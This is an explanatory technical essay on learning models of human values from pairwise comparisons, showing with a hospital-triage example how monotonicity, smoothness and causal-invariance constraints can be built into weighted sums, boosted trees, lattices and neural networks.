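# Building monotonicity, smoothness and causal structure into learned models of human values

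## What is a qualitative constraint on a model of human values?

A value model is a function that scores options by how good people judge them to be. To build one, people rate options or say which of two they prefer, and a training program searches for a function whose scores agree with those judgements. Researchers have built value models for purposes ranging from allocating donor kidneys to comparing a chatbot's answers. A value model is called a reward model when its scores are used to train another AI system, which learns to produce whatever scores highly.

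A qualitative constraint on a value model restricts the form of its scoring function and leaves the exact values to the data. The people who build the model usually know something about the right answer before they collect any data. For example, they may be confident that a longer wait should never count against a patient, even if they have no idea how many weeks of waiting should weigh as much as a given worsening of health. Statisticians call a requirement a shape constraint when it concerns the function's shape, for instance that the function rises or flattens out. Gupta, Louidor and colleagues (2020), in *Multidimensional Shape Constraints*, give the example that a model should predict a higher price for a larger house in the same location, whatever the price per square metre turns out to be.

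A hospital might have more surgical patients than operating slots. It wants a value model f(s, w, a) that scores each patient by illness severity s, waiting time so far w and age a, so that it can treat patients in order of score. To fit the model, the hospital first needs a way to turn people's judgements into numbers.

### From comparisons to scores

Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, built a small model of this kind as a proof of concept. They described eight fictional kidney patients who differed in age (30 or 70), drinking habits before diagnosis, and whether they had skin cancer in remission. They asked 289 people to choose who should get a single kidney in each of the 28 possible pairings, which gave 8,092 comparisons. Asking people to choose between two options is common practice because they often find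 this easier than putting a number on one option alone.

The standard bridge from choices to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. It assumes that every option has a hidden score and that the chance of someone preferring A to B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

The S-shaped function on the right is the sigmoid. Equal scores give a chance of one half, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Freedman and colleagues use an equivalent form in which each patient has a positive strength p, the exponential of the score, and the chance is p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). In their example, 100 people compare each pair among three patients. Patient A beats B 63 times and C 72 times, and B beats C 58 times. The best-fitting strengths are 1.00 for A, 0.57 for B and 0.40 for C, so the model's chance of A over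 B is 1.00 / 1.57, or about 0.64, compared with an observed share of 0.63. The fit is not perfect because the model has only two free numbers to match three observed shares.

When there are many options, each described by its features, the learner fits a function from features to scores instead of a separate score for each option. It adjusts the function to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) identifies as logistic regression on score differences. Because the formula uses only differences, adding ten to every score changes nothing, and a score of zero does not mean "worthless". *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, 2024) argues that even the sizes of the differences matter less than they seem to, because a reward model only needs to rank options correctly, which other methods can also achieve.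 Similarly, when Freedman and colleagues replaced their fitted weights with evenly spaced ones in the same order, the algorithm matched nearly the same kinds of patients with donors in simulation.

Reward models are trained the same way. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed people pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or a computer game. A neural network learned a reward from their choices while an agent learned to maximise that reward. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe in *Beyond Reward Hacking* how developers of language models now do much the same with pairs of responses to a prompt.

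### Why flexible models go wrong where data are sparse

Freedman and colleagues had 289 judgements for each pairing of their eight patients. The hospital's data will be sparser, because severity, waiting time and age each take many values and most combinations will never come up.

A simple weighted sum is rigid, which helps when data are sparse. It applies the same weight for waiting time to everyone, so it also cannot let waiting count for more after six months than before. Neural networks and ensembles of decision trees are flexible enough to fit more complex patterns, but where there are only a few examples, they fit the chance features of those examples.

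Wang and Gupta (2020), in *Deontological Ethics By Monotonicity Shape Constraints*, show how easily an unconstrained model can get the direction of an input's effect wrong where training data is sparse. They trained a neural network on data from 19,064 law students to predict who would pass the bar exam from two inputs, college grade average and score on the law school admission test (LSAT). The students cluster, so parts of the input range are nearly empty even in a dataset of this size. Among students with an LSAT score of 15, the network favoured a grade average of 2.7 over one of 3.5. Among students with a grade average of 2.5, it favoured an LSAT score of 10 over one of 15. In a second dataset, on credit card debt, only 122 training examples concerned people three or more months behind on a payment. The unconstrained model treated people five or six months behind as safer than people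 two or three months behind.

Wang and Gupta point out that even without noise in the records, a large university that gave every student a 2.7 could produce a similar bump. Either way, a college that used the network to admit students would penalise some of them for better grades. The hospital runs the same risk. For example, if the data include only three severely ill patients over ninety who have just joined the list, three odd choices could make the score fall as severity rises.

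### Direction, smoothness and causal structure

The constraint that rules out such a dip is monotonicity in a feature. Following Wang and Gupta, write z for the feature in question and x for all the other inputs. The function f is monotone in z if, for every x, every z and every δ > 0,

f(x, z + δ) ≥ f(x, z)

For a bad feature, the inequality is reversed. In the hospital example, monotonicity in severity means that f(s + δ, w, a) is never below f(s, w, a), so if two patients are the same age and have waited equally long, the sicker one never scores lower. The score can stay the same as severity rises. The condition also does not constrain averages, so sicker patients as a group could still score below healthier ones, for instance if their waits are shorter because the hospital has usually seen them more recently.

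A qualitative constraint can fix the order of a model's coefficients while leaving the distances between them to be estimated from data. *Patients' Experiences and Priorities for Accessing Gastroenterology Care* presents an unconstrained choice model, fitted to 3,114 observations, with a separate coefficient for each of six levels of severity of the reason for referral. The coefficients followed the order of severity: 0, 0.52, 1.43, 1.80, 2.44 and 2.95. A monotonicity constraint would have guaranteed that order, but the model would still have needed the data to estimate the steps between levels, the largest of which is nearly two and a half times the smallest.

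Smoothness limits how fast the score may change. A common form is the Lipschitz bound,

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′)

where d measures how different two cases are and L is the largest permitted rate of change. Suppose the hospital allows the score to move by at most 0.1 per week of waiting. Two patients who differ only by one week in the queue then have scores within 0.1 of each other, and under the Bradley–Terry model people would favour one of them with a chance of at most 0.525. The bound excludes a cliff at twelve weeks, say, where one more day would carry a patient past half the list. It does not say which of the two should come first. Someone also has to choose d, and with it how many years of age make as large a difference as a month of waiting. A related shape is diminishing returns, or concavity, under which each further week adds no more to the score than the week before.

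Unlike monotonicity, smoothness and diminishing returns depend on the scale of the scores. Applying any increasing function to the scores keeps a monotone model monotone, but it can make a gentle slope steep. If only the ranking matters, as Sun argues, then using a smoothness constraint requires a reason to care about the size of the gaps between scores.

Causal structure concerns which inputs may influence the score. Suppose the hospital's records also contain the length of each referral letter. If doctors write longer letters about sicker patients, length will help predict whom people choose, though nobody thinks a long letter is a reason to operate. A feature that predicts judgements without being a reason for them is a spurious attribute. In the simplest case, the constraint is that f(x, z) = f(x, z′) for any two values z and z′ of the spurious attribute, with the other inputs x unchanged.

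The constraint is harder to state for text, because nobody can halve the length of a response without changing something else about it. Wang and colleagues therefore define it for language models using counterfactuals. If T(z) is the prompt and response as they would have been had the attribute taken the value z, the reward r must satisfy r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all z and z′. This condition is called counterfactual invariance.

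Which attributes count as reasons is a moral question. Before collecting any comparisons, Freedman and colleagues asked 100 participants to name attributes that a kidney policy morally ought, or ought not, to take into account. Participants named age most often as a proper criterion, with 80 mentions against 10 as an improper one, but the instructions had given age as an example, which probably inflated the 80.

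### Do the constraints fit the patients?

The hospital can point to a fair amount of support for severity and waiting time. Wang and Gupta cite triage norms for both. Transplant policy in the United States gives sicker patients a higher score, and an emergency room may treat those who have waited longer first if all else is equal. In *OP05 Societal Preferences For Prioritizing Patients*, Reckers-droog, van Alphen and colleagues (2025) had 1,046 members of the Dutch public choose which patients should have surgery first. Worse health before the operation, a longer wait and a larger gain from surgery all raised a patient's priority. *Does the Public Prefer Health Gain for Cancer Patients?*, a systematic review, found that most studies show public support for priority by severity, although the results were sensitive to study design and some suggested a threshold.

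Yet the constraint on severity may fail for the sickest patients. A patient can be so ill that no operation would help, and many people would then give the slot to someone less sick. The Dutch preference for larger gains is only weak evidence of this, because the choice tasks may not have included hopeless cases. In *Understanding citizens' preferences for prioritising patients* (Reindersma, van Alphen and Reckers-Droog, 2026), an interview study built on similar tasks, no patient's quality of life before surgery fell below 65 on a scale of 100. Not everyone accepts that ability to benefit should count, either. *The acceptability of waiting times for elective general surgery* found that large majorities of patients and doctors endorsed priority by clinical need, while patients, surgeons and general practitioners were ambivalent about or opposed to priority by ability to benefit.

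Part of the difficulty is that "all else fixed" covers only the model's inputs. If expected benefit is one of them, the hospital can compare two patients with the same prospects, and the rule that the sicker one should never score lower looks much safer. Without that input, high severity indicates both great need, which is a reason for a higher score, and poor prospects, which are a reason for a lower one. Waiting time has a milder version of this problem. Some of the 25 people Reindersma and colleagues interviewed reasoned that a patient who had waited 18 months could not be an urgent case. They were treating the wait as evidence about severity, which a model with a good measure of severity does not need.

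Age is the feature with no agreed direction. Dutch respondents tended to rank older patients lower, but for deafness they tended to rank them higher. The deaf patients in the interview study were infants of six to twelve months, so that reversal probably reflects age differences of months, not decades. Other people would want age to have no effect at all, which is a causal constraint rather than a direction.

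### Hard and soft constraints

Such doubts affect how firmly a builder should impose a constraint. A hard constraint is one the trained model cannot violate. Gupta and colleagues guarantee this by writing the constraint as inequalities between the model's parameters. For example, if the severity curve consists of straight lines between its values at severity 0, 10, 20 and so on, it never falls as long as each value is at least as high as the one before. The guarantee covers patients unlike any in the data, but also patients beyond help, for whom the constraint may be wrong.

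A soft constraint discourages violations and lets sufficiently strong data override it. Typically the learner minimises

misfit to the judgements + λ × size of the violation

where the builder chooses λ. At zero the constraint has no effect, and as λ grows it approaches a hard one. Wang and colleagues use a penalty of this form on differences in reward between shorter and longer responses. Fageot, Blanchard and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing while preserving monotonicity in comparison-based preference learning models*, use one for smoothness: for every pair of similar options, such as two videos from the same channel, they add a cost proportional to the squared difference between the scores. A penalty that the learner computes only on its training examples, as with the one on length, gives no assurance about cases far from them.

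### Two senses of monotonicity

Fageot and colleagues' title refers to a different kind of monotonicity, monotonicity in feedback, which is a property of the learner rather than the finished function. It holds if a new judgement that A is better than B never lowers A's score or raises B's. Testing it means comparing the same patient's score under the models before and after the new judgement, whereas testing monotonicity in a feature means comparing two patients under one model.

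An example adapted from Fageot and colleagues shows that a model can have the first property and lack the second. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of severity and waiting time, with weights of 0.8 and 0.7. Patient A has severity 1 and patient B has severity 2, and neither has waited. Patient C has severity 0 and a wait of 1. The scores are 0.8 for A, 1.6 for B and 0.7 for C. Now someone judges that A should go before B. The learner can narrow the gap between them only by cutting the weight on severity, say to 0.6. This lowers B's score to 1.2, but it also lowers A's to 0.6, which puts A behind C even though the judgment didn't involve C. The weight on severity stayed positive, so the model remained monotone in severity throughout.

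The difference between A and B did move in the right direction. Bareilles, Fageot and colleagues (2025) call this weaker property pairwise monotonicity. In *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment*, they prove under mild assumptions that a broad class of preference learners has it, at least when the new judgement carries very little weight.

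## What does a constraint add that preference data cannot supply?

An unconstrained model goes wrong where judgements are scarce. Collecting more judgements would help the hospital a good deal, but it cannot entirely remove the need for assumptions. Economists and AI researchers have each proved a version of this.

### Afriat's theorem

Revealed-preference theory is the branch of economics that infers what people want from what they buy. Suppose the hospital buys hours of surgery and hours of physiotherapy each week, at prices that change. A utility function, the economist's counterpart of a value model, scores every bundle of the two. It explains the purchases if, each week, no bundle the hospital could have afforded scores higher than the one it bought. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* that a function giving every bundle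 the same score passes this test whatever the hospital buys.

Economists usually exclude the constant function by assuming local non-satiation, which means that arbitrarily close to any bundle there is a better one. Purchases can then contradict each other. Suppose that surgery costs 2 an hour and physiotherapy 1, and a hospital buys 4 hours of surgery and 2 of physiotherapy. It spends 10, while 2 hours of surgery and 4 of physiotherapy would have cost 8. The hospital could also have afforded a bundle close to the cheaper one and better than it, so the bundle it chose must be strictly better than the cheaper one. If the prices swap the next week and the hospital buys 2 hours of surgery and 4 of physiotherapy, the same reasoning ranks the two bundles in the opposite order. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such contradictions, including those that involve a longer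 cycle of purchases.

The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that whenever a finite set of purchases satisfies GARP, some continuous, strictly increasing and concave utility function explains them. The proof constructs the function. For each purchase t, of bundle x_t at prices p_t, it finds a number u_t and a positive number λ_t, and then sets

U(x) = the smallest, over all purchases t, of u_t + λ_t p_t · (x − x_t)

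Each term is a plane that rises with every good, so their minimum also rises with every good and is concave. Suppose the hospital had instead bought more of whichever service was cheaper, choosing 4 hours of surgery and 2 of physiotherapy when surgery cost 1 an hour and physiotherapy 2, and the reverse when the prices swapped. These purchases satisfy GARP. Setting both u's to 0 and both λ's to 1 gives U = min(s + 2h, 2s + h) − 8 for s hours of surgery and h of physiotherapy. The hospital spent 8 in the first week, so every bundle it could afford had s + 2h ≤ 8 and scored at most 0, the score of the bundle it bought.

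Purchases like these therefore cannot test whether utility is increasing or concave. A hospital that wanted exactly one of those two bundles and considered every other bundle worthless would have bought the same things. Similarly, Echenique (2019) writes in *New developments in revealed preference theory* that the theorem's best-known implication is that assuming a concave utility has no more empirical content than assuming non-satiation.

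This conclusion depends on the kind of data. Dziewulski and colleagues describe settings in which the shapes have testable consequences. If the price of each extra hour rises with the number of hours bought, or if there are infinitely many purchases, some choices satisfy GARP but fit no increasing concave utility. Builders can also test monotonicity under a broader definition of "more". In one of the survey's examples, two outcomes are equally likely, and a buyer spends 2 on a claim that pays 1 if the first occurs. The same money would have bought a claim that pays 2 if the second occurs. A single purchase cannot violate GARP, but this one conflicts with preferring a larger prize at the same odds.

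The hospital's data are comparisons, so it can test monotonicity more directly by asking about two patients who differ only in severity. But Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2019), in *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, note that complete indifference explains any choices, because people have to pick one of the two options even when they don't care which. They rule this out with a fairly weak assumption called local strictness, which says that whenever x is at least as good as y, some option near x is strictly better than some option near y. They prove that, under some technical conditions, this is enough for the estimated preference to converge to the true one as comparisons accumulate. An earlier version of the paper, *Preference Identification* (2018), relied on monotonicity instead.

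With unlimited comparisons, the hospital would not need to impose most shape constraints. If people's preferences rise with severity, the estimate will eventually do the same. But when people make errors, the proof also assumes that they choose the option they prefer more than half the time, which no record of their choices can confirm.

### Telling values from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, imagine a learner that is given what a person would do in every situation and must infer what the person values. They model the person as a reward function R, which contains the values, and a planner p, which contains all the person's skills and biases and turns the reward into behaviour. The learner observes only the result, p(R). Every reward function is compatible with every behaviour, because some planner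 produces that behaviour whatever the reward.

Suppose the hospital's respondents usually put the sicker patient first. Armstrong and Mindermann's construction supplies three odd explanations that fit their choices perfectly:

- They value nothing, and their planner produces these choices regardless.
- They value making exactly the choices they make, and they always do what they value most.
- They disvalue making exactly those choices, and they always do what they value least.

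A sensible explanation of the respondents' choices might be that they want to help the sickest but sometimes misjudge who that is. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives a second explanation that predicts the same behaviour, in which the respondents want the sickest to wait but reliably act against their own wishes.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that we cannot rule out these contrived-looking explanations by preferring the simplest one that fits. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation contains enough information to compute the behaviour, and a short extra program can turn the behaviour into one of the three odd pairs, so the odd pairs are almost as simple as the simplest explanation available. Reversing the two signs also adds little to the program, so the sensible explanation and its double are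 about equally complex. A realistic explanation probably needs a longer program than the odd pairs, because it has to specify how strong each bias is, including why irrelevant numbers seem to sway what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine.

The argument has two weaknesses. First, the claim that realistic explanations are complex is a conjecture, supported by qualitative evidence. Second, complexity depends on the programming language used to measure it, and someone could design a language in which the realistic explanation is the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short. That restriction seems mild, but "reasonable" has no agreed definition.

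Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about what people value or how they err. Monotonicity in severity is one such assumption. It rules out the possibility that respondents secretly want the sickest patients to wait, but not the possibility that they value nothing, since a constant score never falls as severity rises. Another is the Bradley–Terry model, in which people err at random but are more likely to choose the better option. On its own, it treats any consistent habit of choice as a value. If respondents tended to favour whichever patient appeared first on the screen, a model with screen position as an input would learn to score that patient higher.

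Most replies accept the theorem and look for assumptions that are safe enough to use. The blog post *Future directions for ambitious value learning* lists several. A learner could assume a specific type of error, such as giving too much weight to the near future, although any such model of human error will be partly wrong. Researchers could study how the planner works inside, since two planners with the same output may reach it differently. A learner could also assume that what people say they want should mostly agree with what they do. The post also raises the puzzle that people seem to infer one another's goals quite easily. One commenter suggests that people do this by simulating others on their own, similar brains, which would act as a strong built-in assumption.

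Even though all the explanations predict the same behaviour, it matters which one is true because the hospital wants to act on the values it infers. Ranking patients by the reversed reward would put the healthiest first. With ordinary theories, the choice matters less. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains that when two of them make identical predictions, no data will ever change their relative probability, and either can be used in practice.

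*The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* starts from the premise that every method of learning rewards relies on assumptions about ethics and psychology, and that nobody will get them exactly right. It therefore treats as important how much worse the learned reward becomes when an assumption is slightly wrong. A direction constraint such as "severity never counts against a patient" has an advantage here because it is a much weaker claim than a full model of human error, and doctors and patients can argue about it without knowing any statistics.

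### How many pairs monotonicity settles

Constraints also reduce the number of judgements the hospital has to collect. Suppose severity and waiting time have five levels each, and leave age aside. There are 25 distinct cases, which form 300 pairs. In 100 pairs, the two patients differ in only one feature, and in another 100, one patient is both sicker and has waited longer. Monotonicity settles these 200 pairs, apart from possible ties, before the hospital collects any judgements. Only data can settle the remaining 100, in which one patient is sicker and the other has waited longer.

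Monotonicity also means that one judgement can settle several comparisons. Suppose people decide that a patient with severity 4 and waiting level 2 should go before one with severity 2 and waiting level 4. Then anyone who is at least as sick as the first patient and has waited at least as long should go before anyone who is no sicker than the second and has waited no longer. This settles 12 of the 100 open pairs, whereas the same judgement would settle only one without monotonicity.

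The gain shrinks quickly as features are added:

| Features with five levels each | Distinct cases | Share of pairs settled by monotonicity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 66.7% |
| 3 | 125 | 41.9% |
| 5 | 3,125 | 15.5% |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | 1.2% |

Monotonicity settles a pair only when one case is at least as high as the other on every feature. On a single five-level feature, a given case is at least as high as the other in 15 of the 25 combinations of levels, or 60%. Either case may be the higher one, so with k features the share of settled pairs is roughly 2 × 0.6^k. With ten features that is about 1.2%, because each of two random cases almost always scores higher than the other on at least one feature. Finer measurement lowers the share further because it removes ties, and with ten continuous features it is only 0.2%.

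These figures treat all combinations of levels as equally common. When good features tend to occur together, monotonicity settles more pairs. It probably settles fewer in the hospital, where the sickest patients have often joined the list most recently.

Adding age in five bands gives 125 cases and 7,750 pairs. If there were agreement on whether the score should rise or fall with age, monotonicity would settle 42% of the pairs, as in the table. Without that agreement, monotonicity in severity and waiting time settles only 13%, all of them between cases of the same age. If the hospital instead decided that age must not affect the score, the constraints would settle 68%, including 250 pairs that must tie. Excluding a feature can therefore settle more pairs than agreeing on its direction.

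### Learning a weighted sum

Dominance determines the preferred option in few pairs when there are many features, but a model with a simple form can learn about the rest from other judgements. *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) studies weighted sums whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1. It distinguishes between predicting people's preferences on new pairs and recovering the weights.

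Learning to predict people's choices takes little data if they never err. A learner needs on the order of (m + log(1/δ)) / ε random comparisons, where m is the number of features, to ensure with probability at least 1 − δ that it mispredicts at most a share ε of new pairs. Doubling the features therefore at most roughly doubles the data required. The proof does not use the signs of the weights, so this efficiency comes from the weighted sum alone. If the hospital can also choose its questions, knowing the signs saves it at most m questions, because asking about a pair that differs in only one feature reveals the sign of that feature's weight.

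Errors in people's judgements make the signs harder to learn. Suppose one step of a feature adds 0.05 to the score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people choose the better of two cases one step apart 51.2% of the time, so it would take about 6,000 such judgements to be reasonably confident of the direction. A sign constraint supplies the direction without any judgements. Ge and colleagues also show that noise can make efficient prediction impossible. If every pair in the data is close to a tie, each answer is close to a coin toss, and the number of comparisons needed can grow exponentially as ε shrinks. Under the Bradley–Terry model, efficient learning is still possible if the cases are spread out enough to make near-ties rare.

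Noise in people's choices can help recover their weights. Ge and colleagues consider data in which one case in each pair is higher on every feature. Monotonicity already settles these pairs, and people who never err will always choose the higher case, whatever their weights, so their choices reveal nothing about the weights. Under the Bradley–Terry model, how often people err depends on their weights, so their choices can reveal them. With weights of 0.8 on severity and 0.2 on waiting time, people choose a patient who is one step sicker 69% of the time, and one who has waited one step longer only 55% of the time. If the pairs differ in sufficiently varied ways, the error in the estimated weights shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. This depends heavily on the noise model, and such pairs would contain no information about the weights if real people never made mistakes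 on them.

The hospital can avoid relying on errors by choosing its questions. It first asks whether a patient who is one step sicker should go before one who has waited one step longer. If people never err, a yes means that the weight on severity is above one half. The hospital then compares one step of severity with three steps of waiting to find out whether the weight is above three quarters. Each question halves the range, so ten questions narrow the weight to an interval of about 0.001. Ge and colleagues generalise this search to m features, using on the order of m log(√m / ε) questions, where ε is now the permitted error in the weights. The hospital must be able to describe patients with any combination of values, including some that no doctor would ever see. When people do err, it must ask many people each question and take the majority answer, and it needs more people as the range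 narrows and the two patients come closer to a tie.

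## How is monotonicity built into a learned function?

A weighted sum never falls as severity rises if the weight on severity is zero or positive. The hospital can guarantee this with a sign constraint, for instance by having the training program adjust a free number u and use u² as the weight. This takes almost no extra work, and anyone can check it by reading the weights. If the best fit without the constraint would have a negative weight, the constrained weight is usually zero, so the feature has no effect. But a weighted sum still counts every week of waiting the same, and more flexible models need other ways to guarantee the direction.

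Isotonic regression assumes only the direction of the function. Suppose the hospital sorts patients into four levels of severity, and the scores that best fit people's comparisons are 1, 3, 2 and 4, with the middle two in the wrong order. The standard algorithm pools neighbours that are out of order and replaces each with their average, giving 1, 2.5, 2.5 and 4. If a pooled value is then out of order with the next level, the algorithm pools again, so 1, 3, 2, 2 becomes 1, 2.5, 2.5, 2 and then 1, 2.33, 2.33, 2.33. The result is the non-decreasing sequence with the smallest total squared distance from the original scores.

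With several features, isotonic regression can only use pairs of examples in which one is at least as high as the other on every feature, and the share of such pairs shrinks quickly as features are added. In *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) describe the method as effective only when the training data can be partially ordered, which is rare in high dimensions.

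### Additive models and boosted trees

An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results:

f(s, w, a) = f₁(s) + f₂(w) + f₃(a)

If the curves are made of straight segments, ordering the heights of the segments' endpoints keeps the curves for severity and waiting time monotone, while the curve for age can rise and fall to fit the data. Waiting can now count for more after six months than before, but it cannot count for more among sicker patients, because each curve depends on only one feature.

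Decision trees can represent such interactions. A tree sorts patients by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether severity is above 50, and gives the same score to all patients with the same answers. Boosting adds up many small trees, each fitted to the errors of the trees before it. A sum of monotone trees is monotone, so it is enough to keep each tree monotone. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025), a benchmark on credit data, describes how three widely used software libraries (XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost) do this by restricting the splits as a tree grows. The libraries allow these constraints only on numeric features, since categories such as diagnosis have no natural order.

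Later splits can upset the order set by earlier ones, so it is not enough to check that the sicker side of each split gets the higher score. *A better method to enforce monotonic constraints in regression and classification trees* (Auguste, Smirnov and Malory, 2020) shows that LightGBM's solution at the time was stricter than necessary. In an example adapted from the paper, the first split gives less sick patients 0.3 and sicker patients 0.6. LightGBM then required all later groups of less sick patients to score no higher than the midpoint, 0.45, and all later groups of sicker patients to score no lower.

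Now suppose that among the sicker patients, younger ones score 0.8 and older ones 0.5, and that the judgements support a score of 0.7 for less sick younger patients. That score would not violate monotonicity, because sicker patients of the same age score 0.8, but the midpoint rule caps it at 0.45. Auguste and colleagues' faster method raises the cap to 0.5, the lowest score among sicker patients. Their slower method sets separate caps for different parts of the range and so allows 0.7.

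The extra strictness did not reduce accuracy much in a test that used census data on 48,842 people to predict who earned over $50,000 a year. The best new method reduced LightGBM's loss by up to 1% early in training and by around 0.1% later. The slower method can take up to twice as long.

### Neural networks with non-negative weights

A neural network is made of layers of units, each of which takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant and applies a fixed function called the activation. If no weight is negative and the activation never decreases as its input rises, raising an input to the network cannot lower any unit in the first layer, so it cannot lower any unit in the second, and so on up to the score. *Conformal Quantile Regression for Neural Probabilistic Constitutive Modeling* (2026) gives this proof and keeps the weights non-negative by squaring free parameters,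 as in the weighted sum above. The first-layer weights on age can still have either sign, because the hospital doesn't want a guarantee about how the score changes with age.

The weakness of this design is that, with the most common activation, ReLU, the network can only represent convex functions, whose slope never decreases, however many layers it has (Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto, 2025, *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*). ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged, so its graph is flat and then rises, which makes it convex. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives another convex function, and so does passing a convex function through a rising convex one. In the hospital's model, each further week of waiting would have to add at least as much as the one before, so the model could not represent diminishing returns.

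For example, suppose the score should rise with the number of weeks waited, w, and level off at 26 weeks. ReLU can produce this curve as 26 − ReLU(26 − w), but the formula needs two negative weights, one inside the ReLU and one outside. Their signs cancel, so the score never falls as w rises.

Sartor and colleagues generalize this kind of cancellation. If all weights are zero or negative and the number of layers is even, the reversals cancel in pairs and the network is monotone. They prove that four such layers with ReLU can approximate any monotone function. The design they recommend allows weights of either sign. With σ as the activation, a positive weight multiplies σ(x) and a negative weight multiplies σ(−x). Since σ(−x) falls as x rises, multiplying it by a negative weight gives a term that rises with x, as the terms with positive weights already do.

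Earlier networks avoided the convexity problem by using activations that are flat at both ends, such as the sigmoid. This works in theory, but training relies on gradients, so units stuck on a flat part hardly learn. The scores are also bounded, so they level off outside the range of the data even where the trend should continue.

### Min-max networks and lattices

A min-max network computes several groups of rising planes, takes the largest value in each group, and then takes the smallest of those results. Afriat's utility function used only the minimum, which made it concave, but using both steps lets the function bend either way. For example, if s is severity, the larger of 0.2 and s/50 is flat up to severity 10 and then rises. Taking the smaller of that result and 1 makes the function level off at severity 50. With enough planes, the network can approximate any continuous monotone function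 on a bounded range.

Min-max networks are hard to train because only one plane determines any given patient's score, so each example adjusts only that plane, and some planes may never be used. Smooth min-max networks, which Igel introduced in 2024, replace the maximum and minimum with smooth approximations so that each example can adjust several planes at once. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) proposes a variant that passes each maximum through a small monotone network before taking the minimum, and proves that this variant can approximate any monotone function with bounded slopes.

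A lattice is a look-up table with interpolation. The hospital could store a score for each combination of lowest and highest severity with shortest and longest wait:

| | No wait | 52-week wait |
|---|---|---|
| Severity 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Severity 100 | 0.6 | 1.0 |

A patient with severity 50 who has waited 26 weeks is halfway along both features, so their score is the average of the four entries, 0.475. The score is monotone in both features because every entry is at least as high as the one above it and the one to its left, and interpolation preserves that order. A year's wait adds more for the sickest patients (0.4) than for the healthiest (0.3), which an additive model could not represent.

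A lattice with a fine enough grid can fit any continuous function on a bounded range, but the table grows quickly with the number of features. Even with only two grid points per feature, D features need 2^D entries, which is 1,024 for ten features and over a million for twenty. Builders often pass each feature through its own monotone curve, called a calibrator, before it enters the lattice, which then needs fewer grid points. They can also combine many small lattices. Gupta and colleagues used 50 lattices, each covering 6 to 10 of 19 features, to predict which of two intentions lay behind a user's query. At two grid points per feature, these need at most 51,200 entries, whereas one lattice over all 19 features would need 524,288. Deep lattice networks stack layers of calibrators and lattices, and the result is monotone because each layer is.

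### Adding a linear term

Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023), in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*, take a network g whose slope in each feature always lies between −λ and λ, and add a term that rises at rate λ in every feature that should be monotone:

f(x) = g(x) + λ × (sum of the monotone features)

Suppose λ is 0.1 per week of waiting. The network g can fall by at most 0.1 per week, and the added term rises by exactly 0.1, so the total never falls. The total also never rises by more than 0.2 per week, which guarantees smoothness, but the builder has to choose λ large enough to fit the steepest rise in the judgements.

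The weights inside g can have either sign. To keep its slope within the limit, the training program scales down any layer whose weights grow too large. ReLU would reduce the slope at each layer, leaving the network unable to represent some permitted functions. Nolte and colleagues instead use an activation that sorts small groups of numbers. They prove that one version of the design can approximate every monotone function within the slope limit. They had no such proof for the version that trained best, though they found no function it could not fit.

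The LHCb experiment at CERN, the particle physics laboratory, uses the network to decide in real time which collisions to record. The particles physicists look for tend to travel a measurable distance before they decay. In a simplified version of the task with two inputs, an unconstrained network learned to reject candidates that had travelled especially far. Monotone boosted trees corrected this but produced a jagged boundary between accepted and rejected candidates, while Nolte and colleagues' network produced a smooth one. Both monotone models missed a few per cent more of the particles overall, which the physicists accepted in order to detect long-lived and short-lived particles about equally well.

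### Penalties and checks after training

A builder can train an ordinary network with a penalty for violating monotonicity instead of restricting the network's design. *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019) adds this penalty to the training loss at individual points. The method works with any network, but because the constraint is soft, it doesn't guarantee monotonicity at other points.

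Some penalties do not target monotonicity in a feature. *DIM* (2025) fits a straight line to the model's predictions against one feature, across a batch of training examples, and penalises predictions that fall below the line. But the examples also differ in their other features. In the hospital example, the prediction for a very sick patient who had only just joined the list could fall below the line even if the model were monotone in severity.

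In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) show how a penalised network can look monotone when it is not. They trained one on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal records from Florida, to predict who would reoffend within two years. Increasing any of four features, such as the number of prior convictions, should never lower the predicted risk. For one person in the data, varying each of these features separately revealed no violation. But the network gave a higher risk to a hypothetical person who had equal or lower values on all four features and was otherwise identical. Plotting only one feature at a time can miss such cases.

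Liu and colleagues therefore search for violations across the whole input range. In a network of ReLU units, the slope depends only on which units are on. Finding the lowest slope is a mixed-integer linear programme, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be 0 or 1, and standard software can solve it. If the lowest slope is not negative, the network is monotone everywhere in the range. If it is negative, they multiply the penalty by ten, retrain the network and check again.

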